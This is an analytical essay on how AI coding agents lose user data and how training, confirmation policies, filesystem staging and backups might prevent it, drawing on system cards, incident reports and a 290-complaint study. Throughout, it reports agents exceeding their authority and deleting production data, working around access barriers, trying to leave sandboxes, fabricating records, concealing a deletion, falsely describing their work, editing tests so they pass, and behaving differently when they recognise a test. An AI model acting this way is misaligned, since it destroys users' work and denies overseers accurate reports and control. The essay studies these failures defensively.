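Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules partly because training a model on a narrow rule may teach it more than the rule's author intended. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. A model trained on that rule might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to. A strict ban on `rm` could similarly teach an agent to leave every difficult clean-up to somebody else.

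OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to err on the side of caution when a user's goals are unclear, and to minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. This is close to a rule that judges actions by their outcomes and gives larger losses more weight. But it applies only when the goals are unclear, so it doesn't settle how much risk is justified when the task is clear and valuable.

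### A simulated user who keeps changing the files

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while the models were working. OpenAI's training against data loss began with this failure. An agent that finds changes it doesn't recognise may take them for an error and reset the files to a state it knows.

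To train GPT-5.2-Codex to keep a user's edits, OpenAI had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it finished the session without reverting them. OpenAI also built a test of how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores below, where 1 is perfect, come from that document and two later ones, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

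| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Change that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Training with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | The same training, plus a prompt about conflicting edits |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Training to undo only the agent's own changes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | Training to undo only the agent's own changes |

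These results are limited evidence that training with a simulated user helped. Scores had already risen by nine points before OpenAI introduced it, and the first model trained with it gained one point. The 12-point jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the agent to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI doesn't report the two effects separately, so the prompt could account for much of the jump, though the training may also have improved between the two models.

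A second test shows how narrow the lesson was. The agent makes many changes over a long session while the user (or another agent) changes the same workspace. The agent then has to undo only its own changes.

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

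GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding destructive actions in the first test but worse on both measures in this one. If it had learned never to revert anything, it would have preserved nearly all of the user's work. What it learned about leaving edits alone seems to have failed when the task was to remove things.

OpenAI then trained its models on this kind of task. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work far more often than its predecessor but rarely finished the clean-up correctly. GPT-5.5 improved mostly at finishing the clean-up, with perfect reversion up 34 points and preservation up only four. If the second column is the share of runs in which the user's work survived, GPT-5.5 still damaged some of that work in 43% of runs. These cases are deliberately hard, but the same model scored 0.90 on the general test, so a developer who looked only at that score would badly overestimate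 how safe it is to ask the agent for a clean-up.

### What an idle agent would score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the testers planted user changes and data where the agent was likely to overwrite them. An agent could get a perfect score for avoiding data loss by never touching a file, so the card adds a second score that counts a run only if the agent also completes the task correctly.

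| Model | Avoidance | Avoidance with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

An agent that did nothing would score 1.00 in the first column and zero in the second. GPT-5.5 and Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, each got a correct result without overwriting anything in fewer than half of the runs. In the rest, they either damaged data or, more often, left it intact but got the task wrong.

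For earlier models, OpenAI had relied partly on extra cautious prompting, both in these tests and in the released products. It dropped this for GPT-5.6 and trained the models to avoid overwriting while working more autonomously. Sol's avoidance score was five points below GPT-5.5's, which OpenAI describes as slightly lower. (It doesn't give the number of runs, so some of the gap could be noise.)

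An outcome rule would rank GPT-5.5 above Sol on these figures, and a finite penalty usually would too. Sol could rank higher under a finite penalty only if it often completed the task in the runs where it overwrote data, and OpenAI doesn't report how often it did. If Sol completed the task in all of those runs and GPT-5.5 in none of its own, Sol would complete 17 percentage points more tasks and overwrite data five points more often. Anyone who valued the data more than 3.4 times as much as completing the task would still be better off with GPT-5.5.

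OpenAI released Sol anyway, presumably because it valued things that neither score measures, such as working longer without help. That looks like a finite trade-off. The same document reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

The company was stricter with a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the choice as one between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness", according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. OpenAI held it back, as the company confirms in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The decision followed a threshold rule, because extra diligence could not make up for missing the safety standard. However, the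 standard covered behaviour in general, and OpenAI hasn't published a limit for data loss.

The combined score is also flawed, because it counts destroying the user's data as exactly as bad as failing the task. This amounts to a penalty weight equal to the value of one task. On the build server, an agent that maximised this score would delete the old directory rather than stop and ask, even if the directory were 90% likely to hold the only copy, because deleting would still give it a 10% chance of a point and stopping would give it none. Neither score distinguishes a lost comma from a lost day's work. The two scores are more informative together, since an idle agent fails the combined score and a reckless one fails the other.

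### When to ask

Confirmation rules are the closest OpenAI comes to an absolute rule. Before GPT-5.4, the company trained its computer-use models, which work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, to follow one fixed policy on when to ask for confirmation. It now trains them to follow whatever policy appears in their instructions. OpenAI sets the policy for high-risk actions across its platform, and developers can add their own. One advantage is that OpenAI can correct a fault in the written policy as soon as someone finds it, without retraining the model.

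Models follow these policies well but not perfectly. From GPT-5.2 Thinking to the GPT-5.6 family, they scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for financial transactions and for high-stakes communication. Scores for general confirmation stayed between 0.91 and 0.94, with no upward trend. If the scores are shares of cases handled correctly, models got about one in 15 general confirmation cases wrong. None of the three categories is specifically about deletion.

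OpenAI also tests for the opposite fault, asking too often. In the GPT-5.4 tests on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as deceptive behaviour, presumably because a model can put off work by asking for permission it doesn't need. An agent that kept asking because it followed an outcome rule would do badly on this measure. By treating both too few and too many questions as faults, OpenAI accepts that asking has a downside and that some risks are too small to justify it.

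OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the clearest evidence of what a written policy adds. Testers gave the models tasks in realistic workplace software, such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. They ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy in the models' instructions.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
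|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in about one run in 35 without the policy and in none with it. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models went from 2.4% of runs to zero, and Astra took no destructive actions with or without the policy. Language models often ignore a numerical penalty in their instructions, as Wang and colleagues found with quiz questions, but they seem to respond well to a plain instruction to stop and ask before certain actions.

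These zeros are good news, but a small risk could still produce zeros in a limited number of runs. More importantly for choosing between the designs, every task in this test had a safe route to completion, so an agent under an absolute rule and an agent under a sensible finite penalty should both score zero. The test shows that Astra finds the safe route when there is one, but not what it would do on the build server if copying were impossible and nobody answered.

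OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, using another language model to simulate the tools. An automated monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Flagged deletions by Astra were therefore at most that frequent, and the four cases that OpenAI describes involve credentials, permissions and bypassed safeguards rather than deletion. At Astra's overall flag rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would still see about six serious flags daily.

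In November, OpenAI followed this with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The tests for the new models again cover destructive actions in work settings, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This is worrying in an agent that handles data, because it might not report a failed backup.

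Published results for Claude are harder to compare. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final version of Claude Mythos attempted a destructive action in 0.3% of cases in a test about production systems, and that it was less destructive in Claude Code than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has released newer models since.

### What a reward can teach

A written instruction can be absolute, but a training reward is always a number. Suppose a run earns 1 point if the agent completes the task and $b$ points if the user's edits survive. If $q$ is the probability of completing the task and $k$ the probability that the edits survive, the average reward is

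$$R = q + b\,k.$$

Training reinforces whichever behavior has the higher average reward. This amounts to a finite penalty on data loss, with a weight of $b$, even if developers instruct the model never to lose data. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its reward for leaving edits alone.

Under the same reward, an agent can learn caution in one situation and recklessness in another. Let $b$ be 1, and suppose that working around a user's edits gives a 60% chance of completing the task, while resetting the files gives a 90% chance and always destroys the edits. Working around them earns 1.6 on average and resetting earns 0.9, so the agent learns to leave the edits alone. Suppose a different shortcut also gives a 90% chance of completing the task but has only a 10% chance of destroying the user's work. It earns 1.8 on average, so the agent learns to take it. After such training, an agent could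 be very careful with edits it can see but careless with a directory that probably contains nothing.

Rewarding the task only when the edits survive doesn't change this. If the two results are independent, the careful method earns 0.6 and the shortcut 0.81. A developer could raise $b$ or use one of the lexicographic algorithms that Skalse and colleagues tested, but training would still include few examples of rare disasters.

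Training tasks can also reward bad behaviour by accident. If a coding exercise has a test that passes only after the agent empties a locked folder, an agent that respects the lock gets no reward, and the model learns to ignore locks. A constitution would do little to prevent this if thousands of exercises taught the opposite. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and reports that reducing such problems gets harder as models advance.

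### What the models have learned

OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task, combined with a tendency to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Codex models seem to have learned this without a written rule or a deliberate reward for it. An agent with that tendency treats every instruction as an action rule that forbids only the few actions it lists. If told not to run `rm`, it may well truncate the files instead, which also erases their contents.

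Two experiments with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor support this. In one, the agent had just run into a barrier it should have respected, such as an access error or a policy restriction. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes in these tests were mostly low. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra still did so in 2 of 500.

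Explaining why an action is harmful can also deter a model from taking it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. This gives some support to Anthropic's preference for reasons over bare rules, although the task did not involve deletion.

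OpenAI's automated auditors, agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave, found that some models tried to cross the boundaries of their sandbox to recover lost data, and that some made up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI doesn't say what caused either behavior. One would expect an agent that puts data above every other rule to try to leave its sandbox to recover data, and anyone who trains an outcome rule into an agent should watch for it. Making up records would satisfy any training signal that checks only whether the records are there.

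Evidence also suggests that the learned trade-off isn't fixed. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments in which patterns of internal activity associated with calm made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The model behaved somewhat as if its penalty for destructive actions fell when the calm patterns were active.

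Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes all these rates harder to trust. In the replayed Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Excluding runs where either model showed these signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. The models may also recognize tests without their reasoning showing it. In a study that OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the bias can also make models look less careful than they are. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so test scores remain useful for comparing models even where the absolute rates are wrong.

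A developer could test whether a model has learned an absolute rule or a finite penalty by keeping the risk to the data fixed and raising the value of the task. Only an agent with a finite penalty would ever switch to the risky option, and the task value at which it switched would show the size of the penalty. The tests described here can't distinguish the two designs because they report one rate at one level of stakes. But Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstep more often under ordinary task pressure than under malicious instructions, which suggests that today's agents have a switching point and that a sufficiently urgent request might reach it.

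## Would either design have prevented the losses on record?

A real loss could show an agent reaching its switching point. The agent would have to notice that a command might destroy something valuable, accept the risk for the sake of the task, and run the command anyway. An absolute rule would have stopped such an agent, and so would a large enough penalty. But agents also lose data in ways that the choice between the two designs does much less to prevent:

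- The agent misjudges the risk, for example because it thinks a folder holds only temporary files.
- The agent misreads its authority and believes that the user has agreed to the deletion.
- The agent ignores a rule that somebody has given it.

A single loss can involve more than one of these. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a log of the agent's inputs and outputs from before the loss, but few public accounts include one.

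### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database. This happened on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, events went like this:

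1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match.
2. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
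4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the production data. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and deleted the volume along with the backups stored on it. This took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

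Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the token, the single request and the absence of any way to undo it, but differs on two points. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, down to a single environment within a project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. The request would have failed with a token limited to staging. However, these narrower tokens limit which systems a program can reach, whereas Crane wanted to limit which actions it can take, with a token that could change domains but not delete volumes.

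They also disagree about the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster copies at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back, and that Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

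The data was recoverable, but not in time for the Saturday when the rental companies needed it, and nobody could have counted on getting it back. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same kind of request. When that customer asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. An agent that had found this reply would have had good reason to treat the deletion as final.

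### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and it admitted that nobody had asked it to delete anything. It also quoted a rule from its instructions and said that it had violated every principle it was given.

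Taken literally, though, the rule the agent quoted doesn't cover what it did. The rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hasn't explicitly requested, and gives force-pushes and hard resets as examples. The agent deleted a volume through a web request, not a Git command. Crane treats the deletion as a violation of the rule, and whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to cover a production database. But as an action rule, it had the same gap as a list that bans `rm` but permits truncation. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which it did break if its account is accurate.

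The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. When someone asks a language model to explain itself, it writes an answer that fits the conversation, which by then includes the data loss and an angry user. An agent that had knowingly risked the data might have written the same apology. Investigators can use a log to confirm the confession's claims about what the agent did, such as whether it checked the volume first, but not its claim about what the agent believed.

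Agents' statements after a loss are often wrong even about what happened. Zhong and colleagues studied how agents reacted in a collection of incidents and demonstrated attacks. Where the reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 21% apologised. The other 11% gave false accounts, such as claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there or making up recovery steps.

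SOFX's *AI coding agent wipes startup's entire database in nine seconds* reports a different motive, that the agent overrode its instructions because this was the fastest way to finish the task. The agent would then have deliberately sacrificed data for the value of completing the task, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports this. More likely, the agent misjudged which data was at risk and assumed it was allowed to delete a volume to fix a login problem.

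### Three machines that the user didn't name

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a case from the company's internal use of Sol. A user approved the deletion of three remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find their names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking. It killed the processes running on them and force-removed worktrees (extra working copies of a Git project). It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost, and stopped when the user objected. This account is an automated monitor's summary, which doesn't mention Sol deleting the machines themselves.

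Sol seems to have misread the user's approval as covering machines the user hadn't mentioned. An absolute rule with a consent exception would therefore have let it go ahead. A finite penalty wouldn't have helped much either, because Sol would have assumed that the owner placed little value on machines marked for deletion. Comparing the three names with the user's message would have caught the mistake.

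Sol may also have had a warning. Git won't remove a worktree with uncommitted changes unless the user adds a force option. If Sol tried the ordinary command first and then forced the removal, it did so after a warning that work was at risk. But it may have used the force option from the start without checking for changes, and it is unclear from the summary which happened.

The card also reports that Sol can be more prone to exceed its instructions when the system prompt stresses persistence. This would happen if Sol weighs the task against the risk and the prompt makes the task seem more important, but it would also happen if a persistent agent checks less.

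### The July reports

OpenAI released Sol on 9 July 2026, and within a week several users had reported losses. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes three cases, each of which rests on one developer's posts:

- Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac. A screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`.
- Bruno Lemos, a developer, said that Sol had damaged a live production database. In a screenshot, Sol said it had mistakenly run destructive tests, which cleared the tables.
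- Joey Kudish, another developer, said that Sol had finished his task correctly and then started a clean-up he hadn't asked for. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent (a second agent working under the first), which began deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups.

OpenAI's explanation covers the home directories but not the database. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had investigated a handful of reports of deleted files. Most commonly, users had given Codex full access to their machines, without a sandbox or automatic review of risky actions. The model then tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path to the user's home directory, to a temporary folder, but deleted the real home directory by mistake. This can happen if an agent changes the variable in one shell and runs the clean-up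 in another, where `$HOME` still has its original value.

Shumer's case matches this explanation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), a subagent expanded `$HOME` wrongly and ran `rm -rf` on the home directory, and Shumer stopped it only after it had deleted a lot.

An agent that makes this mistake believes it is deleting a temporary folder that it created itself, so it sees almost no chance of losing anything valuable. If it puts that chance at one in a billion, even a penalty of 100 million points lowers its expected score by only 0.1.

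An outcome rule would probably have prevented the loss, since leaving a temporary folder in place is slightly safer than deleting it. But an agent that follows this rule would avoid cleaning up after itself whenever it could. A harness that blocked every `rm` command would have saved Shumer's files and probably Kudish's. It wouldn't have saved Lemos's database, because the command that runs tests doesn't look like a deletion. Developers often write tests that empty the database first, assuming it is a test database.

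Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports, citing The Decoder, that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. This check addresses the mistake more directly than a higher penalty or a ban on `rm` would.

### Losses that are harder to diagnose

In the clearest case of an agent ignoring a rule, which Crane mentions, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then immediately ran more commands, deleting files and stopping processes. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how the tool enforced Plan Mode, which should restrict the agent to reading. The user's instruction was an absolute rule, stricter than any discussed so far, but neither the model nor the harness kept to it.

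The best-known earlier loss is also hard to classify. According to SOFX, in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database belonging to the company SaaStr, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent first tried to conceal the deletion and later said that it had "panicked". That explanation, given after the event, doesn't show whether the agent knew beforehand that it was about to delete live data.

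Some newer reports rest on a single account. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint on Codex's public issue tracker, the user lasertiger reports that the newer model GPT-6 Sol wrecked a server it had only been told to reboot, at a cost of more than $10,000. If this is accurate, the agent went far beyond its authority, but it is unclear why.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone reports that everything in a friend's Documents folder disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used the Codex app on a Mac. Codex didn't have full access, the task was to fill in a spreadsheet, and the session log contained no command that deleted or moved the folder, so the model may not have caused the loss. If the app or something else on the Mac removed the files, no rule or penalty for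 the agent could have prevented it.

### What 290 complaints show about causes

Zhong and colleagues' collection is the best available check on whether these cases are typical. It contains 290 reports from 13 agent harnesses. The three most common were Claude Code with 97 reports, Codex with 61 and Cursor with 37. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

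The model was a cause in 168 reports (58%), the harness in 218 (75%), and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105 (36%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because a report can involve several causes.

| Where the fault lay | Cause | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Took a wrong action | 130 | 45% |
| Model | Didn't follow instructions | 56 | 19% |
| Model | Followed an attacker's hidden instructions | 21 | 7% |
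| Harness | Guard failed | 147 | 51% |
| Harness | Fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 | 45% |
| User | Had switched on automatic approval | 80 | 28% |
| User | Approved a command whose effects weren't clear | 31 | 11% |

The wrong actions include 27 reports of an agent using a tool incorrectly. In one, a misplaced quotation mark led to the loss of an entire drive. In these cases the agent misjudged the risk, as in the `$HOME` deletions. In another 50 reports, the agent went beyond the scope of the task. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In many of the 50, the agent seems to have misread its authority, although in some it may have mistaken which files were which.

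The reports of unfollowed instructions include 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction was no longer in its context. Harnesses shorten long sessions to fit the amount of text a model can read, which can remove a safety rule. A better model alone wouldn't fix this, but a harness could restore the rule every time it shortens the session.

None of the categories covers agents that saw a risk to valuable data and accepted it. The largest group of wrong actions, 76 reports in which the agent pursued the wrong goal, could include some of these cases. In some of those reports, the agent changed a test so that it would pass instead of fixing the code. But the study can't show how often agents knowingly accepted a risk to data, because it didn't look for such cases.

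The reasoning that agents write before they act would be a better place to look. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports that in tests of destructive behaviour, Sol described planned deletions and changes to existing files more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI notes that this makes destructive behaviour easier to observe, but doesn't necessarily mean there is more of it. An agent can plan a deletion without realising that the data is valuable, so a researcher would have to find cases where the agent mentions the value or the risk and proceeds anyway.

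The sample may also exaggerate the harness's share of the blame because it consists of complaints. The researchers took 205 of the 290 reports from GitHub issues, where people naturally describe what the tool failed to block. Claude Code's 97 reports don't show that it is more dangerous than Cursor, since they may reflect how many people use it.

Other losses are probably missing from the sample. Where the researchers could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but people who never notice that a file is gone don't report it, and companies may keep their losses private. Nobody reports a risky command that happens to do no damage, so an agent that accepts a 0.1% risk would appear in the sample about once for every 1,000 times it took that risk. The sample therefore can't show how much useful work an absolute rule would have prevented.

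### What each design would have needed

In principle, an outcome rule would have had an advantage over a finite penalty at PocketOS. Suppose that fixing the credential at once was worth 100 points more than asking Crane, and that the production data was worth 1 million. A finite penalty would then let the agent delete the volume if it put the chance that the volume held production data below 0.01%. At 0.001%, for example, the agent would gain 100 points against an expected loss of 10. Under an outcome rule, it would ask, because asking carries less risk. The outcome rule protects the data even when the agent badly underestimates the risk, as long as it considers the risk at all.

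But the agent would also have asked before thousands of harmless commands, and people turn off protection that gets in their way. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A finite penalty could also have prevented the loss if the agent had checked what the volume held before acting. When the agent estimates a 0.001% chance of data loss, this check saves 10 points of expected loss, so it is worth making if it reduces the task's value by less than 10 points. A query that takes a few seconds would reduce it very little. Here, the query would have raised the estimate to nearly 100%, and the agent would have stopped under either design.

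The same is true of the other losses with a reasonably clear cause:

| Loss | What the agent apparently believed | What a check would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The volume belonged to staging | It held the production database |
| Sol's virtual machines | The user's approval covered them | None of the three names matched |
| Shumer's Mac | The path led to a temporary folder | It led to the home directory |
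| Lemos's database | The tests were safe to run | They would clear live tables |

An agent that has misunderstood a path may misunderstand it again when it checks, so the harness should do the checking where it can. It can replace `$HOME` with the actual path before running a command, look up which environment a volume belongs to, and compare machine names with those the user approved. It can't check everything this way. To determine what a set of tests will do to a database, it would have to read the tests or run them on a copy.

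An action rule needs the same information to cover results that its author didn't list. In 52 of the 290 reports, the harness filtered commands by their text, not their effects. In 77, agents used the shell to do things that the rules for their other tools would have blocked. The PocketOS deletion was a `curl` command, which agents also use for harmless web requests, so a ban on `curl` would have blocked a lot of ordinary work. A rule against deleting production volumes would have been narrow enough to be practical, provided that something outside the model recognised and blocked the request.

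## Can snapshots, backups and approval steps make the choice unnecessary?

A program outside the model can block a deletion, or let it run and keep the means to reverse it. If people could reverse every mistake, the agent's objective would matter much less. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed architecture for AI agents, takes this approach furthest. Before any destructive action, the system must save enough to undo it, so that nothing within the system's control is irreversible.

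*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a mechanism for reversing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

A permanent loss takes two failures. The agent destroys something valuable, with probability $q$, and then nobody restores it in time, with probability $f$. The probability of irreversible loss is therefore

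$$p = q\,f.$$

Suppose the build server's disk is filling up but still has room. Deleting the old directory has a 0.1% chance of destroying the only copy of somebody's work. If the storage provider keeps deleted data for a month, and the owner would notice the loss within that month in 95% of cases, the chance of permanent loss falls to 0.005%. With a finite penalty of 50,000, deleting immediately then scores 197.5, while copying first scores at most 170. A threshold rule with a limit of 0.01% also allows the deletion.

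Under an outcome rule, the agent still stops and asks, because a 0.005% chance of irreversible loss is more than zero. An action rule against `rm` also still forbids the command unless the designer rewrites the rule. Being able to recover data does make an agent with a finite penalty or a threshold more useful.

Keeping deleted data for recovery also doesn't free space on a full disk. The agent still has to move the data to other storage, as it would if it copied the data before deleting it.

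### What each safeguard changes

| Safeguard | How it works | What it reduces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | Changes wait in a separate layer until a person accepts them | The chance that a mistake reaches the real files | The person accepts a bad change |
| Snapshots | The system saves its state at intervals or after each command | The loss, to the work since the last snapshot | Restoring an old state erases later work |
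| Delayed deletion | The provider keeps deleted data for a fixed time | The chance that a deletion becomes permanent | Nobody notices in time |
| Separate backups | A copy sits where the agent's credentials don't reach | The chance that one command destroys every copy | The copy is old or slow to restore |
| Narrow permissions | The agent's credential covers only what the job needs | The chance of a loss, and its greatest possible size | The job itself requires deletion |

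When PocketOS lost its data, its hosting company, Railway, held volumes that people deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). Railway now applies the delay to both. This would have saved PocketOS's data, because its customers noticed the loss the next morning. But a volume deleted on a Friday evening is permanently lost on Sunday evening, before most offices open.

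The undo also depends on a workspace administrator. In the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway customer had tried to recover data by reattaching a deleted volume. According to an automated reply, the volume stays frozen during the 48 hours, and recovering it requires a link that Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. An agent that notices its own mistake may therefore be unable to correct it.

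Backups are only as separate as the permissions that protect them. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default and for up to 60 days on request, but the request that deletes the cluster can also set the retention to zero. Restoring can be destructive too. Railway's guide to Postgres backups warns that restoring a volume from a backup removes any newer backups, so an administrator who goes back too far can't simply try a later one. (The previous volume stays available, unmounted.)

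*CoAgent* (2026), a system for running several agents at once, gives every tool three parts: one saves whatever a reversal would need, one does the job, and one restores the earlier state. Before dropping a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and all its rows. Saving everything is thorough but could take hours on a large database, and the system discards the saved data once the agent's session is final.

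### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of file misuse, also built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that combines staging, snapshots and permissions. It sits between the agent and the real files. The agent works as usual and sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were until the user accepts them.

Existing rollback tools leave large gaps. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that three could roll back only changes made through their built-in file tools, two relied on Git, and Codex had no rollback. Shell commands caused 65% of the damage in the reports, and built-in rollback does not undo their changes. Git covers only the files it tracks, and an agent can delete Git's records. A Cursor agent deleted 90% of a user's project and then crashed, which destroyed the checkpoints needed for recovery.

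Staging in YoloFS works like this:

1. When a command first opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the contents to a separate store and sends all changes there.
2. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as empty but leaves the real file alone. For a rename, it points the new name at the old contents without copying them.
3. A journal records every change in order.
4. At the end of the session, the user sees the net changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

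By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If the agent sees something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still see what went wrong, and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Staging can't help when an agent reads a secret, because nobody can undo the reading. YoloFS therefore adds what Zhong and colleagues call progressive permission. Each path has a rule that allows everything, allows only reading, asks before writing, asks before any access, or denies everything. When a command touches a path that needs permission, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, who can turn the answer into a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. The rule applies to the path no matter which command the agent uses, so an agent can't avoid it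 by switching from `rm` to Python.

To test this, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command causes hidden damage. In one, a program that should only check code for errors deletes source files. Some commands were scripts the agent could read beforehand, and others were compiled programs. The researchers did not tell the agents to look out for damage.

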